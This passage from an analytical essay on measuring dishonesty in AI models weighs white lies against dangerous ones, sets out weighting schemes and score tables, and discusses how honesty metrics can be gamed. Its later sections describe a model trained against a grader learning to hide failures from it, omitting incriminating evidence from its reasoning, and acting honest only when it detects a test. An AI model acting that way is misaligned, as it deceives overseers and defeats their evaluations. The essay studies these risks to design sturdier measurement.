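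Askell and Carlsmith's main argument for strictness is that, because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Courts reason in a similar way when they punish lawyers for invented citations that had no effect on a case.

A second argument is that small lies reveal a disposition that carries over to serious matters. If so, they would be an early warning, and measuring them should take far fewer samples than measuring serious misbehaviour, because small lies should be more common.

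On the other side, Humanist Perspectives' *Lying and Common Sense* presents the consequentialist view that Kant's ban on lying must sometimes give way when the truth would have dire results. For a consequentialist, a count that treats all lies alike can also hide the most harmful ones. If a new model tells 50 white lies instead of 100, but four dangerous ones instead of two, its total falls from 102 to 54. The developer could report 47% fewer lies even though the number of dangerous ones had doubled.

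The two sides are partly answering different questions. A harmless lie can still be a lie and be less bad than a harmful one, so a ban on white lies doesn't imply that they deserve the same weight as dangerous ones. Choosing the weight is harder. In *What's Wrong with Lying?*, Korsgaard criticises the view that even a justified lie is "prima facie" wrong, meaning that there is always something to be said against it. She objects that this view doesn't explain why lying is wrong, so we can't use it to decide when another duty outweighs the duty to be truthful. A score that adds one point for every lie and extra points for harm has the same problem, because nothing in it justifies treating ten white lies, or a thousand, as equal to one dangerous lie.

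Evans and colleagues suggest a compromise in which all falsehoods count but severe ones count much more. A grader gives each claim an accuracy from 0 to 1, and its weight is:

weight = (1 − accuracy)^a

When a = 1, ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.5, add up to 5, and one complete falsehood counts as 1. When a = 4, the half-truths add up to about 0.6. The complete falsehood outweighs them once a is above about 3.3. But severity here means distance from the truth, not harm. An approval date of 1896 for tarvolin would be absurd but harmless, while a dose of 7 mg would be fairly close to the correct 5 mg and might still hurt a frail patient.

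Whether small lies should get full weight depends largely on whether they predict serious ones. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its character. This supports the idea that tolerating white lies in training could do wider damage. However, they illustrate their claim with a hypothetical example about emotional advice, not with measurements of lying.

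Some test results don't fit a simple link between small and serious lies. GPT-5.5's mild misbehaviour rose but its serious misbehaviour did not, and Claude Opus 4.6's honesty scores were uneven. These comparisons can't settle the question, because each involves only one or two models and none was designed to test it. A better study would measure small lies in a few dozen models and check whether they predict serious lies on separate tasks. Researchers could also train one copy of a model to tell white lies and see what else changes.

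Until there is a clear answer, a developer should count every small lie, report small lies separately from dangerous ones, and state which rules define a lie. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a chatbot to hide from users that it is based on GPT-4, and the reply "I'm not sure" is acceptable because the company asked for it. Askell and Carlsmith let Claude decline to confirm which model it is, but not lie about it, so the same reply would probably count as a small lie under their rules.

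### One score or a table

A single score is easy to compare and hard to quote selectively, but it can be misleading if it isn't weighted. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up. They recommend comparing models section by section.

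The pass mark also hides severity. A grader model rates each response from 1 to 7 five times, and the response counts as compliant only if its median rating is at least 6. A response with a median of 5 therefore lowers the overall score as much as one with a median of 1.

A table could have a row for each kind of fault and a column for each level of severity, so that readers could apply their own weights. For the invented models, it would show 30 harmless guesses for A and four potentially dangerous hidden failures for B. The two models tie if one of B's errors is 7.5 times as bad as one of A's (30 ÷ 4). Anyone who thinks a false assurance about a dose is more than 7.5 times as bad as a harmless guess would prefer A.

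In such a table, an error's row should depend on evidence and logs, which can separate honest mistakes from guesses stated as fact, contradictions and hidden failures. Misleading truths need their own row. The column should depend on expected harm, and the estimate of harm should account for how hard the error is to detect. Confidence needs a separate score because it can be judged only over many claims. Honest mistakes should appear in the table because they can hurt people, but they shouldn't count towards dishonesty.

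The main drawback of separating faults by kind and severity is that it takes more data. Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts cover 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts each, which is too few to learn much about any one part. A table with five kinds of fault and three levels of severity has 15 cells. If a model's 1,000 answers contain 60 faults, the average cell has only four, and a drop from four to two could easily be chance.

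Averages can also miss rare but revealing behaviour. Evans and colleagues recommend searching for the worst falsehoods a model can produce. A perfect record is probably unrealistic, but they think a developer could demand that a model never lies to hide an earlier mistake. An automated tester would ask follow-up questions after each false answer and check whether the model corrects itself or defends the error.

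### Gaming the weights

A developer that chooses the weights after seeing the results can often choose the winner. B wins if a hidden failure counts five times as much as a harmless guess, and A wins if it counts ten times as much. Both ratios sound reasonable. The developer should therefore publish the weights before the test, or report the results for a wide range of weights.

The denominator offers another opportunity, since padding lowers a claim-level error rate. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures to make this harder.

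Publishing the weights in advance doesn't help if the developer trains the model against the grader that assigns them. Suppose a model hides ten failures and the grader catches eight. After training, the model still hides ten, but the grader catches only two, so the reported number falls by 75% with no gain in honesty. Each basis for the weights can be gamed in a similar way. A model could learn to sound less certain without becoming better calibrated, or to leave incriminating evidence out of its written reasoning. Evans and colleagues also warn that a developer could avoid a finding of dishonesty by building a system whose beliefs nobody can interpret.

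Using a related model as the grader raises a similar concern. In Guo and Wolfe's test, GPT-5 Thinking graded all the models and also got the highest score. They checked the grading instructions against human labels on hypothetical responses. This offers some protection, but it doesn't show whether the grader gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

A developer can make the measure harder to game by keeping one grader out of training and having people check a random sample of answers, including those that no grader flagged. To find hidden failures, the checkers should compare the model's reports with the logs. They should also review real conversations, with users' consent, because a model might be honest only when it recognises a test.
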